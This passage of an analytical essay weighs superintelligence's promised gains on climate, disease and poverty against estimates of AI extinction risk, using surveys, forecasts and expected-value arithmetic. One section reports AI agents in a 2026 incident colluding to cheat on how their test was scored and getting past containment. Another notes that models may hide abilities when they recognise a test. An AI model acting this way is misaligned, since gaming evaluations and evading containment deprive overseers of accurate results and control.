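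Then somebody has to build the equipment, a constraint AI companies already face themselves. Developers have planned far more data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the grids there can support, and power equipment is scarce. These companies are still waiting for grid connections, even though they are some of the richest in the world and have better access to AI than anyone else.

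Land is also scarce. New forest that absorbed ten tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare each year would have to cover about 530 million hectares, or 1.6 times the area of India, to remove the 320 billion tonnes in UNEP's lowest path within 60 years (own arithmetic). People already farm or live on much of the suitable land. AI could help by making meat substitutes good enough to free up pasture, but farmers would have to agree to turn it into forest.

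Better knowledge helps most where a clean technology is missing or too expensive. Stern and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The agency lowered its estimate to about 35% in 2023, as some of these technologies reached the market. Much research is still needed, on clean steel and aviation fuel for example, but people could make most of the cuts with equipment they can already buy.

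People who put their hopes in AI can reasonably reply that a cheap enough technology changes the politics. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and governments that had resisted climate policy began to buy solar panels because they were cheap. Solar power should provide more than 60% of the growth in electricity generation to 2030, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, and could overtake coal by 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which cut off much of the Gulf's oil, gave countries another reason to switch. The governments that could not agree on an electrification goal in Antalya are electrifying anyway. Evans reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025.

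Solar power is a strong example, but it also shows how long the process takes. Solar panels became cheap because Germany and other countries subsidised them when they were expensive, and Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories and learned from making them. An AI could have suggested better designs, but somebody would still have had to pay for the early panels and build the factories. Even with all this solar power, the IEA still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century under the policies governments have announced. Stern and colleagues also expect AI to have a minimal effect on how fast solar and wind power spread, because both are already so cheap.

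Some remedies would need public money however cheap they became. Solar panels sell because people want electricity, but nobody has a use for most of the carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air. Removing 320 billion tonnes would cost $160 trillion at $500 a tonne. At $50 a tonne it would cost $16 trillion, or about $270 billion a year for 60 years (own arithmetic). An AI that cut the price that far would make an otherwise hopeless policy affordable, but voters would still have to agree to pay for it.

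### Disease and poverty

AI looks more promising in medicine, where lack of knowledge is a larger part of the problem. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. He predicted that such AI would achieve in 5–10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50–100. He thought this could prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also acknowledged that experiments take time, some data don't exist yet, and people and laws slow progress.

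AI-aided science has produced one great success, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins when scientists had worked out only a small fraction of them in the laboratory. Its makers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, and biologists everywhere now use it. But knowing a protein's structure is only an early step towards a drug. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had helped to choose the drug's target and design its molecule. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20 in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, so larger trials need to confirm it.

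Results in materials science have been more mixed. DeepMind's GNoME system proposed more than two million new crystal structures, which might include better materials for batteries or solar cells. In 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Listing candidate materials is much easier than developing one that can be manufactured.

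Delivery also limits what medicine can do. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, but the disease still kills around 100,000 people a year. Laboratory work on the first malaria vaccine began in 1987, and the World Health Organization did not recommend it until 2021. AI could have shortened the design work and perhaps some of the trials, but researchers would still have had to wait to see whether vaccinated children caught malaria.

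Amodei was less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" was economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half of it from AI helping governments and companies make better decisions. At that rate, incomes would rise about sixfold in ten years if the population stayed the same (own arithmetic). No large country has grown that fast for so long, and China managed roughly half that rate in its best decades. In the IEA's modelling, the growth from AI goes mainly to rich countries and office-based services. Growth has done more to reduce poverty than anything else, so even a fraction of Amodei's scenario would be a very large gain. But corruption, war and bad government often keep countries poor, and Amodei doubted how much intelligence could do about those.

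### Which gains need superintelligence

The argument's second premise is that the gains depend on the risky system, so it matters which kind of system each gain requires.

Narrow tools, which do one job such as forecasting wind or predicting protein structures, account for nearly all the benefits counted so far. Joshi classified 150 of his 154 claims as "traditional" AI, though the true share is probably somewhat lower because he included unclear cases and specialised text generators. The other four claims came from a Microsoft document and concerned things like helping sustainability staff to digest information. None of the four required a superintelligence. Stern and colleagues assumed AI in its current form, and the IEA counted only existing uses. Marcus pointed out that narrow tools use little power. They also carry little extinction risk, so their benefits are no reason to build a system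 that might take over the world.

General AI working under human direction could add much more. Such systems can already write software and help plan experiments, while people choose the goals and check the results. They might speed up work on clean steel or malaria by doing in weeks what would take a research group months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much this would be worth. These systems also carry some risk, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed, but it is much smaller than the risk from a system that no human could supervise, so these gains can't count in favour of taking that larger risk.

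The remaining gains are those that people could not achieve even with the help of capable AI, or could achieve only much later. Advocates of superintelligence believe that these gains are the largest, and they may be right. If AI systems can do a century of biology in a few years, waiting for people to approve each step would lose most of that speed, because a human research director can read only so many results in a day. Some problems, such as ageing, may also be too complicated for people to manage at all. The millions of tireless AI geniuses that Amodei describes would arguably already count as a superintelligence, in which case the most ambitious advances promised in medicine would be among these gains.

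The relevant benefit of superintelligence is only what it would add to general AI under human direction. Suppose that general AI would deliver cheap clean technology for everything by 2050, and that superintelligence would deliver it by 2040. The climate benefit would then be ten years of avoided emissions, or about 0.2°C of warming at today's rate (own arithmetic). The same delay would do more harm in medicine. Malaria alone kills about 600,000 people a year, so ten years would mean about six million deaths (own arithmetic), and longer lives for everyone would be worth far more than preventing those deaths.

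Physics also limits what a superintelligence could do. Separating a tonne of carbon dioxide from ordinary air takes at least 120 kilowatt-hours of energy, whatever the design. Today's machines use more than ten times as much, so better designs could save a lot of energy. But even a machine that reached this minimum would need about 38,000 TWh to remove 320 billion tonnes, which is more than all the electricity the world generated in 2025 (own arithmetic), so removal on this scale would require building new power stations.

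Superintelligence might make the greatest difference in politics, but its use there is also the most troubling. It might find a bargain that suits both India and the oil exporters, or make it easy to check that countries keep their promises. People could still refuse, and some probably would. A system that could impose an agreement over their objections would no longer be under human control, and existential risk includes that kind of outcome.

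In practice, these kinds of system are harder to separate than this sorting suggests. The same companies build general AI and use the income from it to pursue superintelligence. Nobody can say exactly where a system stops being a capable assistant and becomes something its makers can't supervise. An advocate could therefore argue that society can't get the benefits of general AI without taking the larger risk. That would be true if neither governments nor the companies themselves could stop development at that line, but even then it wouldn't follow that dealing with climate change requires a superintelligence.

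## How likely extinction from AI is

Every estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is a judgement, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. Published estimates range from below 0.01% to 99%, partly because people are answering different questions. Many of the figures quoted as extinction risk also include outcomes that people would survive, and some cover the next ten years while others have no end date.

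### What AI researchers estimate

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

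AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About half the respondents gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that another quarter put the risk at 1% or less.

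These surveys measure existential risk, because the question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it doesn't know how much of the probability its respondents assign to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Headlines that researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of AI killing everyone therefore overstate the result.

Critics have also objected to the surveys' wording and funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took a "doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because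 the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Others objected that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruists, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously. The surveys do provide that information, but van Erven's objection is still a reason not to use the exact percentages.

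The answers are also inconsistent. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%. The median for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind was 5%, although it should be at least as high because it includes cases where humans can't control AI. In the later survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect all occupations to be automatable until 2098.

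Response rates were also low, at 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies that its invitations didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI also gave a median of 5%, so that figure can't be due only to people with a strong interest in the subject. There could still be bias in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

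In the worst case for bias, everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation would have put the risk below 10%. The respondents who put it at 10% or more would then be only about 4% of those invited, but that is still some 760 published AI researchers (own arithmetic). The survey therefore refutes the claim that only a few cranks are worried, though it can't establish what the whole field thinks.

Asking AI systems adds little evidence. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, and the answers varied much less than people's did. He thinks the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written, including these surveys.

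### Experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on one-off surveys by having participants debate their forecasts. Its tournament, which Hadshar describes, ran from June to October 2022 and included 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. They made predictions alone and then in teams, and saw one another's reasons. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

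Even the lower figure, which covers only extinction, is almost four times Ord's 1-in-1,000 estimate of existential risk from climate change (own arithmetic). Ord estimated the existential risk from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for climate change.

It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI about a 2% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it about 9%. Two companies' systems reached that score in July 2025. This favours the experts on the speed of progress, but it doesn't necessarily make their estimates of extinction risk more accurate.

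FRI has since run a regular panel, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its May–June 2026 round. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters therefore expect AI to do serious harm, and their low extinction figure in 2022 probably reflects doubt that such harm would kill everyone.

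The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate is 2% if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Someone who expects AI to transform energy and medicine is assuming something like the second scenario, and should use the higher figure.

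Extinction is less likely than a catastrophe on this scale. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%, which matches the superforecasters' and experts' medians in the 2022 tournament. Their extinction estimates were about a fifth to a quarter of those figures. Applying the same ratio to a 10% risk of catastrophe gives an extinction risk of roughly 2% (own arithmetic). That is close to the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points.

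### Why informed people disagree

Some individuals give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on preventing misalignment, puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together. All three estimates appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it below 0.01%. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon but gives no figure, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm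 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

The people whose estimates make the news aren't a fair sample. Irving repeated his estimate in a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. The group behind the series found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This kind of selection can have a large effect on the estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event began.

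Much of the remaining disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. For AI to kill everyone, somebody must build a superintelligence, it must be misaligned, people must fail to stop it, and it must then kill everybody rather than only take power. Suppose one person gives the first step an 80% chance and each later step 50%, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Her total is 10%. Someone who gives the first step 40% and the others 10% each gets 0.04% (own arithmetic). Their estimates differ by at most a factor of five at any step, but their totals differ by a factor of 250.

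Many sceptics doubt the last step. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that building a deadly virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of parts, and that one mistake ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered that a clever enough system could trick a scientist into doing the work. The obstacle Xing describes is real for today's scientists, but the dispute is about a system much cleverer than they are. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a prediction nobody can test isn't a scientific claim. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, including those near zero.

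In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Many experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least tended to worry least. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

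More discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement much. FRI brought together a group of sceptics and a group of worried people whose estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither side moved much. The groups looked for questions that events would answer by 2030, but even one of the best would probably close the gap by only about one point. Much of their disagreement was about timing. They were closer on the next thousand years, for which the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%.

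### What the 2026 incidents add

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence about the middle steps. Investigators from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat. The researchers running the test didn't know what was happening, and other developers later disclosed similar incidents, according to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr. These cases show that AI agents can work together against their makers' wishes and get past the barriers meant to contain them. They don't show that the agents wanted to harm anyone, could have resisted being switched off, or could do in the physical world what they did on a network. Anyone who doubted that AI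 agents would behave like this now has reason to raise their estimate, but the step from hacking a company to killing eight billion people is as uncertain as before.

Developers don't usually publish an extinction probability with a new model. The safety documents released with a model, known as system cards, mostly report whether it has reached set levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI's original scheme, as Häggström describes it, graded models from "low" to "critical" on hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting independently, and used the highest grade as the overall rating. Nobody can convert a "high" rating for hacking into a chance of extinction, because it describes only what the model can do. Developers that judge the danger directly tend to use words rather than numbers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic called the risk that sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model would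 contribute to a catastrophe very low but not completely negligible. That is compatible with Hubinger's 10%, because his figure covers every system that anyone might build over ten years.

Häggström doubts that the tests behind these ratings can be trusted for much longer. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do, so the developer would have to rely on the model's honesty even when testing whether it is honest.

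### When the safety calculation may be wrong

Unlike AI developers, the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had a theory from which they could calculate the danger. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the figures and thought this practically impossible. The question still came up, and before the Trinity test in July 1945 Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico.

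Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in their 1946 report. Hot air loses energy as radiation, so the fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Even with assumptions chosen to favour ignition, they found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6, but only at temperatures far beyond what their bombs could reach. Their conclusion was right, but the Castle Bravo test in 1954 showed that bomb designers could also get their physics badly wrong. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. It did react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

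Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a general lesson about such calculations. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made a slip in the arithmetic. The total risk is therefore

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

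Suppose a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(harm) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million (own arithmetic). That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

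Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is that reliable. A second argument was more reassuring, that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying them. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

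The formula doesn't give the risk if the argument fails, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The formula also lowers the estimates of confident pessimists. Suppose the risk is 5% if an argument is wrong. If someone argues that the risk from AI is 99%, with a 30% chance of being wrong, the total falls to about 71%. If someone else argues for 0.01%, with a 10% chance of being wrong, the total rises to about 0.5%, fifty times the original figure (own arithmetic). Hattiangadi and colleagues would need to be extremely sure of their reasoning for their estimate of the risk to stay "minuscule".

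Rough numbers are still worth using. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that when a choice can't be avoided, we have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements, although how to choose with them is a separate question. But these numbers are rougher than a figure like 0.38% suggests. After its 2022 tournament, FRI gave some members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in percentages. One FRI employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought that the experts and superforecasters would be less affected because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. AI Impacts adds that someone who meant 0.0001% would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. Both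 replies are plausible, but an experiment on experts would be more convincing.

A low estimate of the extinction risk from AI would be much easier to trust if there were evidence for it like the evidence that particle colliders are safe, which is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI has no comparable track record, because people have lived with powerful technologies before but never with anything more intelligent than themselves.

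## The expected-value calculation for climate change

If expected value is the right rule, the highest acceptable extinction risk depends on how good the world would be without the AI and how good it would be if the AI succeeded. For climate change, the highest acceptable risk is about 1% on very generous assumptions and far lower on realistic ones.

### The break-even formula

Let W₀ be the value of the world if nobody builds the AI, and W₁ its value if somebody builds it and it works. Extinction has a value of 0. If the AI causes extinction with probability p and otherwise works, the expected value of building it is

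(1 − p) × W₁ + p × 0 = (1 − p)W₁

Building it is the better choice when this exceeds W₀, which happens when

p < 1 − W₀/W₁

The right-hand side is the *break-even risk*. Under the expected-value rule, an AI that made the world 10% better would justify a risk of up to about 9%, and one that made it twice as good would justify up to 50% (own arithmetic). Many people would refuse a 50% risk of human extinction however large the gain, but their objection is to the rule itself.

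The formula assumes that the AI is certain to work if it doesn't kill everyone, that humanity faces no extinction risk without it, and that the choice is now or never.

### Climate deaths against everyone alive

Take the case most favourable to the AI, in which it prevents all 83 million deaths that Bressler projected for a world 4.1°C warmer. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If each life counts as one unit, W₁ is 8.2 billion and W₀ is 83 million less, so the break-even risk is

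1 − 8.117/8.2 ≈ 0.01

or about 1% (own arithmetic). At that level of risk, the AI would kill about as many people on average as it saved.

AI is unlikely to prevent every climate death. If it has a 30% chance of helping, and would then prevent 30% of the deaths, the expected saving falls to about 7.5 million lives and the break-even extinction risk to 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100 (own arithmetic). Both 30% figures are illustrative, and the second is generous. By linear interpolation between Bressler's death totals for 2.4°C and 4.1°C of warming, preventing 30% of the deaths would require end-of-century warming to be more than half a degree lower, whereas AI roughly like today's might avoid about a tenth of a degree.

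The superforecasters' median estimate of the extinction risk from AI, 0.38%, is four times this break-even risk, and the experts' 3% is more than thirty times as high. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% is under the break-even risk, but doubts about how capable AI will become should also lower the 30% chance that it delivers the climate gains.

The break-even risk also depends on the projected death toll. At the 2.8°C of warming that UNEP expects under current policies, a rough upper figure is 26 million deaths, which lowers the break-even risk from 0.09% to about 0.03%. But at the upper end of Bressler's range, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes three times as many deaths as in his central estimate. If the whole toll also tripled, it would be about 250 million, and the break-even risk would be about 0.27%, still below the superforecasters' figure (own arithmetic).

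These calculations count all deaths equally, whether of an 85-year-old in a heatwave in 2095 or a five-year-old next year. Heat and cold kill mainly people who are old or ill, while extinction would kill people of every age. If a climate death costs ten years of life on average and extinction would cost the average person forty, the original 1% falls to about 0.25% (own arithmetic). Discounting lowers it further, because most climate deaths come late in the century. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death in 2090 counts about half as much as one now.

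The 1% figure is also inconsistent, because the 83 million deaths include people who are not born yet and the 8.2 billion lives at stake do not. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, nearly ten billion more people will be born by 2100. Adding them to the lives at stake lowers the break-even risk to just under 0.5% (own arithmetic). Excluding future people from both figures also lowers it, because many of those who would die from warming late in the century are not born yet.

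### Counting the people who come later

If extinction would prevent the lives of 10¹⁶ future people, a figure Häggström takes from Bostrom, then preventing all 83 million deaths would justify an extinction risk of only about 1 in 120 million (own arithmetic). This assumes that an unborn person counts as much as a living one, and that all those people will exist unless AI causes extinction.

The calculation also leaves out deaths from warming after 2100. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so some of the people it harms will live long after that date. If warming would kill 1% of every future generation and the AI would prevent this, the break-even risk would return to 1%, however many generations there were (own arithmetic). People seem very unlikely to go thousands of generations without adapting or cooling the planet. But an advocate of the AI can fairly object if the calculation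 includes later victims of extinction and leaves out later victims of warming.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, questions how large the future really is. In the simplest model he discusses, which comes from Ord, each century of human life has the same value v and humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

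The more likely someone thinks humanity is to go extinct anyway, the fewer future lives they should expect extinction from AI to prevent. A risk of 20% per century gives an expected future of only four centuries, while a risk of 0.1% gives nearly a thousand. Four centuries at the present birth rate would add about 52 billion people. Counting them and everyone alive now, the break-even extinction risk for preventing all 83 million climate deaths is about 1 in 700 instead of 1 in 120 million (own arithmetic).

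They can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger is temporary. Under the *time of perils* hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. Supporters of advanced AI could reply that a friendly superintelligence is one of the few things that might make the hypothesis true.

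### Trading one extinction risk for another

That reply leads to a much stronger argument for accepting some risk. If the AI also protects humanity from other causes of extinction, the gain and the loss are of the same kind. Let b be the chance that humanity dies out if nobody builds the AI, and c the chance that something else kills everyone even if the AI works. If survival is worth V, then W₀ is (1 − b)V and W₁ is (1 − c)V, and building the AI is worthwhile when

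p < 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − c) = (b − c)/(1 − c)

V cancels out, so the size of the future does not affect the answer. When c is small, the break-even risk is roughly b − c, the amount of other extinction risk that the AI removes. An AI that reduced the background risk from 5% to 1% would break even at an extinction risk of about 4% (own arithmetic).

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against accepting extinction risk whenever the reward is good enough. It compares doing so to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round, which ends in death whatever the prize. The post makes an exception if AI would convincingly lower the total risk of extinction. A commenter added that a successful AI might make humanity permanently safe, so that nobody would have to gamble again.

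The best-known figure for an acceptable risk is 2%, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what the quantum theory of gravity is or why anything exists. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02".

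Häggström uses the term more broadly, to mean the highest extinction risk from AI that a person finds acceptable. He says Aaronson would accept the 2% because AI might save us from other dangers. Aaronson did write in the same post that he wanted to see whether AI could help with climate change, war and other crises, but he didn't tie his 2% to that hope. He discussed the other dangers again in a follow-up post, but there the 2% is an estimate of the risk rather than the most he would accept.

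In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play such a part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century "way higher" than 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He therefore favoured going ahead, with extreme caution.

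If the two chances are equal, the AI's expected benefit only equals its expected harm. His conclusion therefore depends on the "perhaps higher", or on giving extra value to the knowledge he hoped to gain. His background risk also includes outcomes short of extinction, since he imagined survivors "huddled around the fire" arguing about whether AI was to blame.

Aaronson had little evidence for the chance of rescue. He said in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* that he could imagine a story that began with GPT-5 and ended with the world saved as easily as one that ended with his children's deaths, and he saw no reason to think the deaths a thousand times likelier. Being able to imagine two outcomes equally well doesn't make them equally likely, though his point is a fair answer to somebody who is certain of doom. He has since become more worried. In *If Anyone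 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, he conceded that the two had seen further ahead than he had and that the least he could do was "update", so his 2023 figures may no longer reflect his view.

### How much other risk there is to remove

Ord put the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, so reducing it could justify only a small risk of extinction from AI. Assuming, as before, a 30% chance of success and a 30% reduction in climate risk, the break-even risk from AI is about 1 in 11,000 (own arithmetic).

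Ord put the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, the same as for climate change, but the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, so the case for AI as protection against other risks depends mostly on pandemics. Removing all three risks would justify an extinction risk from AI of up to about 3.5%. Ord's estimates for every danger except AI add up to about 9% (own arithmetic), compared with 10% for AI, so on his figures even an AI that eliminated all the others would not quite make up for its own risk. Mandel (2023) reviewed forecasts and opinion surveys and likewise found that people see a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from artificial general intelligence than from other existential threats.

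There may be even less literal extinction risk for AI to remove. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes how he and two colleagues at RAND looked for ways AI could wipe out humanity using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They considered only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would want to, and found that it would be very hard, though not impossible. This is reassuring about AI, but it also weakens the case for AI as a protector. If a determined attacker would struggle to kill everyone by these means, a war or an accident is even less likely to do so. The commenter on LessWrong calls the extinction risk from anything other than AI "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future.

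A nuclear war that left survivors would still matter greatly to anyone who cares mainly about people alive now. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills two billion people, and AI would halve that chance. AI would then save an expected 100 million lives, more than all the climate deaths Bressler estimates. Saving that many lives would justify an extinction risk of about 1.2% (own arithmetic). If the calculation includes 10¹⁶ future people, it would justify a risk of only 1 in 100 million, unless the war would also keep humanity from recovering.

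### Whether AI would lower the other risks

Many advocates assume that AI would reduce these dangers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found five speakers who expected superintelligence to solve threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) claims more cautiously that AI could automate many measures against other catastrophes, provided the AI itself is safe.

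AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI might have recognised the error, which came from sunlight reflecting off clouds. But a system that passed warnings on automatically would have removed the one person who doubted them. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of research, lists such automation errors among the dangers of using AI in nuclear command. It also warns that deepfakes could deceive leaders in a crisis, and that AI could make a country less confident that it could still strike back after an attack. A country without that confidence has more reason to fire first. The review found no good estimates of how likely any of this is.

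For pandemics, much depends on which abilities come first. AI could help design vaccines, spot outbreaks earlier and check orders for dangerous DNA, but it could also help somebody design a pathogen. An attacker has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. A superintelligence might eventually run such a defence very well, but the companies trying to build one will release many less capable systems along the way, and the calculation should include any pandemic those systems help to cause.

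*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that AI would add little danger if thousands of molecular biologists could already end civilisation. Even a superintelligence 100 times as likely to do so as one biologist would add only as much risk as increasing their number from 3,000 to 3,100. Humanity's expected survival time would then fall by about 3% (own arithmetic). But Vermeer's findings make the starting assumption doubtful, and an AI that gave a biologist's skills to millions of people could add the equivalent of far more than 100 biologists. If the assumption were true, humanity would already be in so much danger that the case for an AI protector would be very strong.

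AI might also change these risks by speeding up science. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models how faster research brings dangerous inventions sooner but may make later years safer. It uses yearly extinction risks of 0.00016% from superforecasters and 0.00385% from experts. A programme that sped science up by one year would reduce the danger on balance only if it cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% of its level. The model assumes that a year of science cuts ordinary death rates by about 0.26%. If it cut extinction risk by no more than that, faster science would make humanity less safe. To protect humanity, AI would therefore have to improve defences in particular, not just research in general.

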